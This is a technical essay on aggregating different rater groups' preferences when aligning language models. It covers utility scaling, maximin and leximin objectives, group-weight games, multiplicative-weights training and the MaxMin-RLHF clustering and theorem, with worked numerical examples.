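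People with the firmest preferences get the least weight, so a group's reward model can misstate its members' average utility even before anyone compares the model with another group's.

### Expected utility needs more than levels

The theorem that derives leximin from level comparisons doesn't apply to lotteries, as the squaring example showed, because the average of squared utilities is generally not the square of the average utility. Rescaling the utilities preserves the maximin ranking on expected utilities only if it replaces every $u_g$ with $a + b u_g$, using the same *a* and the same positive *b* for all groups. With *n* groups, the developer therefore has to set a zero and a unit for each of *n* − 1 groups relative to the remaining group's scale.

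Even if we know how each group ranks lotteries, we need not use expected utility to measure how well off it is. *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont 2012) gives an example in which a person's score for a lottery is the share of all available lotteries that she likes no better than that one. A lottery she prefers always gets a higher score, so the scores represent her preferences, but they are not linear in probabilities, as expected utilities are.

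In the running example, the usual max-min lottery gives group 1 a score of 0.49 and group 2 a score of 0.65. Applying maximin to these scores instead raises C's probability from 83% to 91% and lowers group 2's expected utility to 5.44. Both calculations use the same preferences, so to choose between the two lotteries, the developer needs a view about what makes a person well off.

### How much welfare comparisons can hide

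Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a developer who wants high average utility can lose because of missing information. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same consistency κ. An alignment method's distortion is the largest ratio, across populations, of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

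When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

The bound is about 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.5 at κ = 5. In the running example, utilities range from 0 to 10 with κ = 1, which is equivalent to a range of 0 to 1 with κ = 10, so the bound is about 5.

The loss arises because choice probabilities change less and less as differences grow. In the earlier variant where A harms group 2, for example, the harm hardly changed the pooled marks.

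Standard RLHF does worse than the bound. Its distortion is at least roughly κ when there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in κ, and it is unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are drawn in a correlated way. Nash learning from human feedback matches the bound with or without the limit. This method looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons.

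Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from people with the same utilities would reveal those utilities up to an added constant, and that this is enough to bring the distortion of average utility down to 1. It isn't enough for maximin. Consider two groups and two responses, with utilities between 0 and 1 and equal consistency. Group 1 prefers A by 0.5 and group 2 prefers B by 0.5, and both of these cases fit:

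| | Group 1: A, B | Group 2: A, B | Maximin picks | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 | A | 0.5 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | B | 0.5 |

The two cases produce identical comparison data, even with unlimited comparisons from correctly labelled raters. The safest policy is a coin toss, which gives the worst-off group 0.25 in either case, half of what it could have had. With *k* groups that each favour a different response by 0.5, the same construction leaves some group with at most 1/*k* of the best achievable minimum. Gölz and colleagues' bounds concern the average, so they don't limit this loss for a developer who uses maximin.

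### Scaling each group from 0 to 1

A common remedy is to rescale each group's utilities so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. Sprumont defines this scale through lotteries. A person's utility for an option is α if she likes it exactly as much as a lottery that gives her best option with probability α and her worst otherwise. He then applies leximin and calls the rule relative egalitarianism. Rescaling cancels any constant added to a group's utilities and any positive factor multiplying them. Both groups in the running example already have utilities from 0 to 10, so the best lottery is still C with probability 5/6 and B otherwise.

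Sprumont proves that leximin applied to utilities on a 0–1 scale is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and two further axioms. His framework contains only people's preferences over lotteries, with no information about how well off anyone is, so both the 0–1 scale and leximin have to follow from the axioms.

One of the new axioms, preference for compromise, applies when everyone strictly prefers one of two options to the other, but they don't all prefer the same one. If everyone likes a third option strictly more than their less preferred option of the two, and no more than their preferred one, society must rank the third option at least as high as whichever of the two it ranks lower. Sprumont grants that the compromise may be very poor. For example, a response worth 0.1 to each group counts as a compromise between A and B.

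The other axiom, independence of inessential expansions, determines the scale. It requires the ranking of existing options to stay the same when new ones are added, as long as nobody's best or worst outcome changes. Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason to insist on this axiom and defends it mainly as practical, so the formal argument for the 0–1 scale is only as strong as that practical defense.

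The scale depends on which responses are on the list. When only A and C are available, C is group 1's worst response and group 2's best, so the rule chooses each with probability 1/2 and group 2's expected utility is 2.5. Adding B makes C a middle option for group 1 and raises group 2's expected utility to 5.83. Sprumont thinks some dependence of this kind is right, because an option can become a compromise when a more extreme one is added.

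But an irrelevant response can have the same effect. Suppose we add a response worth 5 to group 1 and −10 to group 2. Both groups prefer A to this response, so no sensible policy would use it, but it stretches group 2's scale and makes A and C look more acceptable to that group. The best policy becomes 91% C and 9% A, and group 2's expected utility drops from 5.83 to 4.55.

Sprumont confines his rule to ethically acceptable options and says that deciding which ones qualify is a fundamental ethical issue. That decision is difficult to make for a language model's responses, because the model can write almost anything, including responses far worse for a group than any that raters have seen. If the developer instead scales each group's utilities by the best and worst responses in a sample, the scale depends on the two estimates most likely to be extreme by chance.

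Scaling also removes differences in how much each group has at stake. A group whose utilities run only from 4.9 to 5 ends up with the same range as one whose utilities run from 0 to 10. Sprumont assigns 1 to anyone who is indifferent, so that person never determines the minimum, but someone with even a slight preference can.

### Measuring from a reference point

Another approach subtracts what each group would get from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

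$$\max_\pi \min_g \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_g] \Big)$$

Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward removes the constant for every prompt. The developer can estimate this expected reward by sampling responses from the reference policy and averaging their rewards. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, the expected reward starts at 5.67 for group 1 and 5 for group 2. The best lottery under maximin picks C with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9, and each group gains 0.56. If the rewards are accurate, the maximin solution can't leave any group worse off than before training, because keeping the reference policy gives every group a gain of 0.

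This measure treats the starting point as fair. Suppose the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. Group 1 starts from 8.7 and group 2 from 1.5. The policy that maximises the lowest gain gives A 65% of the time and C 35%, which raises each group by 0.25. Group 1 ends at 8.95 and group 2 at 1.75, which the objective counts as an equal outcome.

The developer can instead measure how far each group falls short of the best policy for that group alone, and minimise the largest shortfall. This also removes the constant, but she has to find each group's own best policy, and the rule favours groups that would lose a lot by not getting theirs. Suppose there is also a response worth 30 to group 1 and nothing to group 2. Maximin in true utilities can give both groups 7.5 by using this response a quarter of the time and B otherwise. Minimising the largest shortfall uses it three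 quarters of the time and B otherwise, so group 1 gets 22.5 and group 2 gets 2.5, each 7.5 short of its best.

A win rate against a fixed baseline avoids reward scores. Each group's utility is the probability that its raters prefer the model's response to the baseline's, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the baseline draws A, B and C with equal probability and ties count as half a win, the best policy gives C about 98% of the time and B otherwise.

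Win rates are easy to measure, but they record only how often a group prefers the policy's response, not how strongly. Group 2 prefers C to A more than 99% of the time whether A is worth 0 or −100 to it. A group that barely cares which response it gets prefers the policy's response about half the time under every policy, so its win rate can keep the minimum near 50% while other groups' results change. Careless raters who mark at random also pull a win rate towards 50%, which makes a badly served group look better off than it is.

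The baseline matters as much as the reference policy. If the baseline always answers A, group 1 can score at most 50%, and only when the model also answers A. Maximin then chooses A every time, so group 2 never gets the answer it prefers.

The table shows group 2's true expected utility under the policy that each measure selects. The uniform policy is both the reference and the baseline.

| Measure | Rewards as given | Group 2's rewards minus 6 | Group 2's rewards doubled |
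|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 5.83 | 8.33 | 3.85 |
| Scaled from 0 to 1 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Gain over the reference policy | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Shortfall from own best | 5.83 | 5.83 | 7.06 |
| Win rate | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 |

All the alternatives to raw reward remove the constant. Doubling still affects gains and shortfalls. A larger scale makes group 2 look better off in raw reward, but it also makes the group's shortfalls look larger. The results in the first column agree closely partly because the two groups in this example have equal ranges and nearly equal averages.

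### Asking how well off people are

Economists who model choices often fix the zero of the utility scale by assuming an outside option that is worth 0 to everyone. Aouad and colleagues do this, and they fix the unit by assuming that the random part of each person's choice has the same distribution. For a language model, the outside option might be declining to answer. If declining is worth 4 to group 2 and 0 to group 1, treating it as 0 for both subtracts 4 from group 2's utilities. The best lottery then becomes an even mixture of C and B, and group 2 gets 7.5.

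Direct ratings are the only remedy here that involves asking people about their levels of utility. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They train on one simulated comparison per respondent and measure welfare with held-out ratings, so they can check a policy against data other than the comparisons that produced it. Their guarantees, however, concern each group's welfare relative to its own best fixed lottery.

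Ratings are comparable only if people use the scale in the same way. Suppose group 1 rates A, B and C at 10, 0 and 7, while group 2 avoids extreme answers and rates them at 3, 7 and 5. Maximin on these ratings chooses C 7/9 of the time and B 2/9 of the time, which gives group 1 an average true utility of 5.44 and group 2 an average of 6.11. This error is smaller than the one from subtracting 6, but a developer can't assume that errors in real ratings will be small, and a group could also understate its ratings on purpose.

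### What published max-min methods do

Chakraborty and colleagues' training algorithm computes each group's expected learned reward, selects the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. It doesn't put the rewards on a common scale. A wrong constant in a group's reward doesn't change the direction of any one group's policy update, but it can make the algorithm keep choosing the wrong group.

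Their paper does contain a measure that removes the constant. A group's alignment gap is the KL-penalised reward of the best policy for that group minus that of the policy under study. They use the gap to analyse ordinary RLHF, not to decide which group their own method should help. In their larger experiments they report win rates against the starting model, so training and evaluation use different measures of how well a group is doing.

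*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) follows the same rule of helping the group with the lowest average reward. It fits the groups' reward models through a shared layer, which lets a small group benefit from other groups' data. It also defines each group's shortfall from its own best policy, but uses it to compare estimation methods. Earlier work subtracts a fixed baseline, which the paper omits for clarity because its results also hold with the baseline included. The baseline cancels when two policies are compared for the same group, but it can change which group ranks lowest.

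One of their lemmas shows how easily this assumption goes unnoticed. It equates the worst-off group under the max-min policy with the group whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out over responses. A group's ideal policy is the one that is best for that group under the KL penalty. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its ideal policy or that policy's entropy, but it can change which group is worst off, so the lemma can't hold for every choice of constants. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the entropies are 0.19 for group 1 and 0.04 for group 2. Subtracting 20 from group 2's rewards gives it the lowest reward under every policy, yet group 1 still has the higher entropy.

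The simulated raters in these papers also make the unit arbitrary. In Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment, one group always prefers the more positive text and the other always prefers the shorter one. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred. When preferences are perfectly consistent, a Bradley-Terry model can always improve its fit by moving the two responses' rewards further apart. The spread of the fitted rewards then depends on the model's constraints and on when training stops, and a group whose preferences are easy to predict tends to get a wider spread.

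A developer using such a method can test how much the result depends on the scale before she trains anything large. For each of a few candidate policies, she can compute every group's raw reward, gain over the reference policy and win rate, and check whether the same group comes last on all three measures. If it doesn't, she has to decide which measure best describes being badly served, and she can't settle that by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

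## Solving for the max-min policy

Once the groups' rewards are on a common scale, a developer can look for the policy with the highest minimum. For a single prompt, the objective given earlier reduces to

$$\max_\pi \Big( \min_g \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_g(y)] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

Ordinary preference training needs a single reward for each response, which this objective does not provide. Group 2 has the lowest reward if the model always gives C, and group 1 does if it always gives B, so which group's reward counts depends on the policy she is trying to find.

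### A game between the policy and the weights

The lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average that anyone can form from them, because an average is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest number. If $w$ stands for the group weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, then

$$\min_g \, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g] = \min_w \sum_g w_g \, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]$$

The problem is now a game. One player chooses the policy to make the objective high, and an opponent chooses the weights to make it low. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928, it does not matter who moves first. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use this to let the opponent go first:

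$$\min_w \max_\pi \Big( \sum_g w_g \, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

With the weights fixed, the inner problem is ordinary preference training on a single reward, $\sum_g w_g r_g$. Its best policy has the same form as before, with the weighted sum as the reward:

$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\sum_g w_g r_g(y)/\beta\big)}{Z(w)}$$

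Here $Z(w)$, the normaliser, is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To see why this policy is best, substitute it into the inner objective, which then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(w) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w)$$

The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals $\pi_w$. The inner maximum is therefore $\beta \log Z(w)$, and the opponent's best weights are those that minimise it. This problem is much smaller than the original, with one unknown per group instead of one per response. It is also convex, so every local minimum is global. When there are many prompts and the developer takes the minimum after averaging over them, she averages $\beta \log Z$ over the prompts and uses the same weights for all.

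The slope of $\beta \log Z(w)$ with respect to $w_g$ is group *g*'s expected reward under $\pi_w$. At the minimum, all groups with positive weight have the same expected reward, since otherwise the opponent could lower $\beta \log Z(w)$ by moving weight from a better-off group to a worse-off one. Any group with zero weight has an expected reward at least as high.

### What the rule supplies

A max-min policy is therefore the best policy for some weighted sum of the groups' rewards. A utilitarian developer and an egalitarian one can train on the same kind of objective and differ only in how they choose the weights. The utilitarian uses population shares, while the egalitarian has to solve for weights that depend on the available responses, not on the size of each group.

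In the running example without a KL penalty, the opponent wants weights that make the best available response as poor as possible:

| Weight on group 1 | Weight on group 2 | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 6.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 5/12 | 7/12 | 4.17 | 5.83 | 5.83 | B and C tie |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 5.6 | B |

The minimum value is 5.83, reached with weights of 5/12 on group 1 and 7/12 on group 2, and it equals the utility that the best lottery gives each group. Because the groups make up 0.8 and 0.2 of the population, each member of group 2 counts as much as 5.6 members of group 1 under these weights.

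A developer who knew the weights could still go wrong. B, C and every mixture of the two score 5.83 on the weighted sum, so a training run could return B, which gives group 1 nothing. Only the mixture with C at 5/6 makes the groups equal. A KL penalty removes the ambiguity because it leaves a single best policy for each set of weights. With a uniform reference policy, the solutions are:

| β | Weights (group 1, group 2) | Probability of A, B, C | Expected utility (group 1, group 2) |
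|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0%, 17%, 83% | 5.83, 5.83 |
| 1 | 0.47, 0.53 | 17%, 28%, 56% | 5.56, 5.56 |
| 10 | 0.39, 0.61 | 29%, 36%, 35% | 5.35, 5.35 |
| 100 | 0, 1 | 32%, 35%, 33% | 5.50, 5.17 |

At β = 100, the penalty stops the policy before group 2 catches up, so group 2 remains worse off and has all the weight.

The formula for $\pi_w$ also means that a developer can try different weights without retraining. Xiong and Singh describe a result, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Ruizhe Shi and colleagues, for combining policies that are each the best for one reward. If $\pi_g$ is group *g*'s own best policy under the KL penalty, then

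$$\pi_w(y) \propto \prod_g \pi_g(y)^{w_g}$$

Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change $\pi_g$, so where each group's reward scale has its zero affects the final policy only through the weights.

The result depends on the model being able to use lotteries. Suppose C gave both groups 4, instead of 7 and 5, and the model had to give a single response. Maximin would choose C, because A and B each leave one group with 0. But C would not maximize any weighted sum, since for any weights either A or B scores at least 5.

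### Updating on the worst-off group

The simplest algorithm, from Chakraborty and colleagues, works on the original objective without computing weights. Each round, it updates the policy to increase the worst-off group's reward minus the KL penalty. It does this with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The algorithm returns the policy from the last round.

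For three responses, a simpler update is enough to show what happens. Ignore the KL penalty, and in each round multiply every response's probability by $e^{0.1 r}$, where *r* is its utility for the group that is currently worst off, then rescale. Starting from equal probabilities:

| Round | Group updated on | Probability of A, B, C afterwards | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 33%, 33%, 33% | 5.67 | 5.00 |
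| 1 | 2 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 4.01 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 31%, 31%, 38% | 5.76 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 17%, 47%, 35% | 4.20 | 6.50 |

The first update helps group 2 but pushes group 1 well below the old minimum, and the second reverses most of that. The policy still makes progress because the probability of C, which both groups like reasonably well, rises from 33% to 38% over the first two rounds. A eventually disappears from the policy.

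After that, the policy repeats a cycle of twelve updates, five on group 1 and seven on group 2. The algorithm never computes the weights 5/12 and 7/12, but it spends those fractions of its rounds on the two groups. The lowest expected utility keeps moving between 5.38 and 5.82, so the result depends on when the developer stops training. Multiplying by $e^{0.5 r}$ instead would make the lowest utility fall to 2.64 once per cycle. With $e^{0.01 r}$ it would stay above 5.78, but the policy would take about ten times as many rounds to reach that level.

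This algorithm also changes depending on where the developer takes the minimum. To train one comparison model, Son and colleagues average each group's reward over several sampled responses to a prompt, then use the lowest average for that prompt. This way, a group's poor results on a whole class of prompts can't go unnoticed.

### Multiplicative weights

The other algorithm keeps explicit group weights and adjusts them gradually. Each round has three steps:

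1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Compute each group's expected reward under that policy.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{-\eta \mathbb{E}[r_g]}$, where η is a small positive step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

Weight shifts from groups that did well to groups that did badly. Group Robust Preference Optimization adjusts its weights similarly but uses training losses, so a group with a high loss gains weight.

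In the running example with no KL penalty, equal starting weights and η = 0.05, the first rounds are:

| Round | Weight on group 1 | Best response | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | C | (7, 5) |
| 2 | 0.475 | C | (7, 5) |
| 3 | 0.450 | C | (7, 5) |
| 4 | 0.426 | C | (7, 5) |
| 5 | 0.401 | B | (0, 10) |
| 6 | 0.525 | C | (7, 5) |

Each round of C lowers group 1's weight, because group 1 does better than group 2. In round 5 group 1's weight is below 5/12, so B becomes the best response. Group 1 then gets nothing, and its weight jumps back up. By round 7 the weights are equal again and the cycle repeats.

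Each round's policy always chooses C or always chooses B, with a lowest utility of 5 or 0 respectively, so none of them is the max-min policy. But the policy is C in five of the six rounds and B in one, so a developer who picks a round at random and uses its policy gets the best lottery, which gives each group an expected utility of 5.83.

### Why the guarantee is about the average

The usual guarantee for multiplicative weights is also about the average. Let *v* be the max-min value without a KL penalty, *G* the number of groups, *T* the number of rounds and *R* the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Then

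$$\min_g \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_g] \;\ge\; v - \frac{\ln G}{\eta T} - \frac{\eta R^2}{8}$$

The proof combines two facts. The policy in each round is the best one for the current weights, so the weighted reward is at least *v*. A standard bound on multiplicative weights shows that the weighted reward, averaged over the rounds, exceeds the average reward of the worst-off group by at most the last two terms. These facts give no such guarantee for the last round's policy on its own.

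The term with *T* shrinks as training goes on, but the term with η does not, so a large step size can leave a shortfall that more training won't remove. At η = 0.1, the example ends up alternating between A and B, which averages only 5 for each group. With the best choice of η, the shortfall is at most $R\sqrt{\ln G / 2T}$, and bringing that bound down to 0.1 in the example takes about 3,500 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual result can be much better, as in the six-round cycle.

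A KL penalty can also make the last round's policy usable. Without the penalty, a slight change in the weights can switch the best policy from C to B. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly, so the weights settle if the steps are small enough. At β = 1 and η = 0.05, the weight on group 1 starts at 0.500, moves to 0.486, 0.479 and 0.476, and approaches 0.474. A smaller β makes the policy more sensitive to the weights, so the steps must be smaller too.

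### When the policy is a neural network

Both the theorem and the guarantee assume that the developer can choose any lottery over responses. A neural network violates this assumption in several ways.

The minimax theorem requires a set of policies that contains every mixture of its members. The policies that one network can represent may not form such a set, and the objective is not concave in the network's parameters. The best policy the network can represent may therefore not maximize any weighted sum, and training may stop at a local optimum. The guarantee also requires the developer to find the best policy for the current weights in each round. She cannot do this, so she takes a few gradient steps before starting the next round.

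Averaging is also harder, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their response probabilities. To use the average policy, she has to save the models from many rounds and draw one at random for each response, or train a new model on responses drawn this way. Returning the last model is simpler, but the guarantee does not cover it.

The estimates are also noisy, which matters most near the solution, where the groups' utilities are almost equal. Under the best lottery in the example, the difference between the two groups' utilities for a single response has a standard deviation of 4.5. Averaging over 64 sampled responses gives a standard error of 0.56, so if the true gap is 0.2, picking the worst-off group from that average is not much better than chance. Noise affects multiplicative weights less, because a small error changes the weights only slightly. When the update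 uses only the worst-off group, the same error can select the wrong group and send the whole update in the wrong direction.

### A group that nothing can help

If we add a third group whose utility is 2 whatever the model does, the lowest utility can no longer exceed 2. Every policy that gives groups 1 and 2 at least 2 each reaches that maximum, so maximin ranks all these policies equally. They make up about 86% of all possible lotteries over A, B and C, including one that picks A 20% of the time and B 80%.

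The KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of the reference policy, so if that policy is uniform, training changes nothing. The algorithm that updates on the worst-off group also makes no progress, because it selects the third group in every round and that group's reward gives it no direction to move in. A developer would see that the lowest reward never improves and might blame the optimiser.

Leximin avoids this by solving a series of maximin problems:

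1. Maximise the lowest utility among all groups. Here the result is 2.
2. Find the groups that are stuck at this value. For each group, maximise its own utility while keeping every other group at 2 or above. Group 3 cannot rise above 2, but groups 1 and 2 can.
3. Require group 3 to keep its 2, and maximise the lowest utility among the remaining groups. The result is 5.83 for each, from the usual lottery, and both groups are now stuck.

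The procedure stops when every group is stuck, which takes at most as many rounds as there are groups because at least one group gets stuck in each round. Otherwise, for each remaining group, some policy would raise it above the current minimum without pushing another below it. An equal mixture of these policies would raise all the remaining groups at once, so the minimum would not have been the highest possible.

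This argument also works only if lotteries are allowed. If the model had to give either A or B outright, the highest minimum would be 0, yet each group could get 10 from one of the two responses. Neither group would be stuck at 0, so the procedure could not continue.

The group weights shorten step 2, because a group with positive weight in the solution must be stuck. In the example, the first solution puts all its weight on group 3, so that group is stuck. With a KL penalty, the developer should keep the requirement on group 3 separate from the penalty and maximise the lower of the rewards of groups 1 and 2, minus the penalty. At β = 1, this gives groups 1 and 2 5.56 each.

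The developer also has to allow some tolerance, because her estimates contain errors. The tolerance limits the priority of the worst-off, so she should choose it with that in mind. In the earlier example, maximin gave up everything group 1 had for the sake of the third group, whose utilities were −1, −0.99 and −1. Exact leximin does the same, because it puts that group's 0.01 first. If she accepts a loss of 0.01 in the first round, every policy passes, and the next round returns the lottery that gives 5.83 each to groups 1 and 2.

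### Leximin in the selection of citizens' assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a version of the same problem. They must select a panel of volunteers that meets quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a framework for choosing the panel by a lottery that makes the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. The lottery over panels corresponds to the policy, and a volunteer's chance of selection corresponds to her utility.

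Suppose a panel of two needs one person under 30 and one older person, and four younger and two older people volunteer. The lowest chance of selection cannot exceed 25%, because the four younger volunteers share one seat. Under maximin, giving the two older volunteers 25% and 75% is then as good as giving them 50% each, but leximin gives them 50% each.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) tests leximin and other algorithms on nine real selection problems. For the heaviest computations, it replaces leximin with maximin, which runs much faster on large problems and behaves similarly on the properties tested. This substitution isn't safe for every purpose, since in the example above maximin could give one older volunteer a third of the other's chance of selection.

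Leximin may not determine a single lottery, because different lotteries over panels can give each volunteer the same chance of selection. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) compares algorithms that reach the same selection probabilities. Some use column generation, which builds the lottery by adding panels one at a time, and their panels were less diverse than those from a method that makes the lottery as random as possible. For a language model with a uniform reference policy, minimising the KL penalty is the same as making the policy as random as possible, so the penalty can be used to choose among policies that give the same group utilities.

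### Learning the rewards and the policy together

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, analyse learning rewards from a limited number of comparisons. They fit a reward for each party, find the range of rewards that are plausible given the comparisons, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable rewards in that range. This discourages policies that depend on responses with little evidence about them.

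They call one of their objectives leximin, but it has no tie-breaking. For each prompt, it subtracts the reward of each party's worst response from that party's reward, takes the lowest result among the parties, and then averages over prompts. This makes the tie problem even worse, because the third group's worst response is as good as its best. Its measured reward is therefore 0 for every response, and every policy ties on that prompt. A later version of the paper calls the rule egalitarian and takes the lowest of the parties' expected rewards over all prompts.

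The first version proves that the shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per party, if rewards are linear in known features and the data cover the relevant responses well. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The bound applies only to the lowest reward and guarantees nothing about the second-lowest.

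### Max-min at decoding time

A developer can also apply the rule while the model is writing, without retraining it. Son and colleagues' method does this for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, though it could use groups of people instead. It builds a response in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens (short pieces of text). For each block, the reference model proposes 16 candidates, and value functions trained in advance predict the final reward on each objective if the reference model wrote the rest. The algorithm searches for the objective weights that minimise the log-normaliser over these candidates, then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value.

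This method only approximates the game. The value functions assume that the reference model will finish the response, but the same procedure will choose the later blocks too. Keeping the best candidate also replaces the lottery with a single choice. In the running example at β = 1, C has the highest weighted value, so the method would always give C if all three responses were among the candidates. Group 2 would then get 5 instead of 5.56, although always giving C also maximizes the expected minimum.

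The weights are only approximate. The method's update multiplies each objective's value by its current weight, so if we rescale the weights to sum to 1, the update settles where weight times value is equal across objectives, not where the values are equal. In the example, this would shift the policy $\pi_w$ slightly, changing the groups' values from 5.56 each to 5.76 and 5.37.

The method's main setting, λ, plays the role of 1/β. Son and colleagues expect a low λ to spread the weights evenly and a high λ to concentrate them, and their experiments agree. The exact solution does the opposite in the running example, where the lowest λ puts all the weight on group 2 and the highest leaves the weights fairly even. Their update rule helps explain the difference, because it starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when λ is low, so the weights stay close to equal.

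They tested the method on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A response won if the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores beat the lower of the reference model's two scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method won 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6%. Even if GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so this is little evidence that solving for the weights helped. With reward models as judges, the advantage over other methods was larger, up to 20% in some settings, but the value functions had been trained to predict those same reward models' scores. As the number of objectives rose towards ten, the worst score fell for both methods, though the max-min version stayed ahead.

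Solving for the weights makes decoding less than 5% slower than it is with fixed weights. The candidates add far more time, and the method takes 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the plain model. To avoid this delay, Son and colleagues trained a model on the method's responses. That model ran as fast as the plain one and won 57.9% of the time.

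## MaxMin-RLHF from comparisons to a trained model

Solving for the max-min policy requires a separate reward for each group, but developers usually have only a collection of comparisons, often with no record of which group each rater belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) trains a model from such comparisons. It sorts the raters into clusters, fits one reward model per cluster, and then trains a single policy, always updating on the cluster that is currently worst off. The paper also gives a theorem about how a pooled reward model affects minorities and tests the method on two language models.

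### Sorting raters by their choices

The clustering uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when an important label is missing, in this case each rater's group. The developer decides how many clusters there are, starts with a reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the cluster whose reward model makes her choices most probable.
2. Refit each cluster's reward model to the comparisons of the raters now in it.

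If a rater preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$ on her *i*-th prompt $x_i$, her cluster is

$$\arg\max_g \prod_i \sigma\big(r_g(x_i, y_i^+) - r_g(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

If the refitting is exact, neither step can make the whole set of choices less probable, so the procedure eventually settles. It may settle on a poor division of raters if the starting models are poor. For example, if two starting models are identical, the procedure has no basis for assigning a rater to one cluster rather than the other.

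Suppose the two reward models already equal the utilities in the running example, and a rater prefers C to A, B to A and C to B.

| Her choice | Probability under group 1's rewards | Probability under group 2's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 4.7% | 99.3% |
| B over A | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| C over B | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0002% | 0.66% |

The three choices together are about 3,000 times more probable under group 2's rewards, so she joins group 2, even though her last choice goes against that group's ranking.

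The developer needs a dataset with rater identifiers so that she can tell which comparisons came from the same rater. She doesn't need reward levels to be comparable across clusters until the algorithm has to pick the worst-off cluster.

The assignment rule also ignores the size of the clusters. Suppose one cluster contains 80% of the raters and another contains 20%. A rater has made only one choice, which the large cluster's reward model gives a probability of 50% and the small cluster's gives 60%. The rule puts her in the small cluster, but there is a 77% chance that she belongs in the large one. The usual form of expectation-maximisation takes size into account and can divide a rater between clusters. This makes little difference when each rater has made many choices, but with only a few, the rule can put the majority's choices into the minority's data.

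Chakraborty and colleagues tested the clustering on 60 simulated users, split evenly into two groups with opposite instructions. For example, one group was told to prefer answers a schoolchild could understand, and the other to prefer answers only a PhD student could understand. After the fourth round, every user was in the right cluster. They report similar results for three such pairs of groups. This is an easy test, because everyone in a group follows the same one-sentence instruction and the groups are the same size.

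Once the reward models are ready, policy training proceeds as described earlier. The finished model doesn't use the clusters, and everyone gets responses from the same policy.

### The impossibility theorem

The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the alignment gap, which here is the KL-penalised reward a group loses when the developer trains on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. The bound depends on how distinctive the group's preferences are, measured by total variation distance (TV). For a single pair of responses, TV is the difference between two groups' probabilities of preferring the first one. In the running example, the groups prefer A to C with probabilities of 95.3% and 0.7%, so their distance is 0.946.

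Let $p_g$ be group *g*'s choice probabilities and $\eta_g$ its share of the marks. Group *u* is distinctive if it is further from some group *j* than any other group is:

$$\epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \neq u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j) > 0$$

The theorem then states that

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

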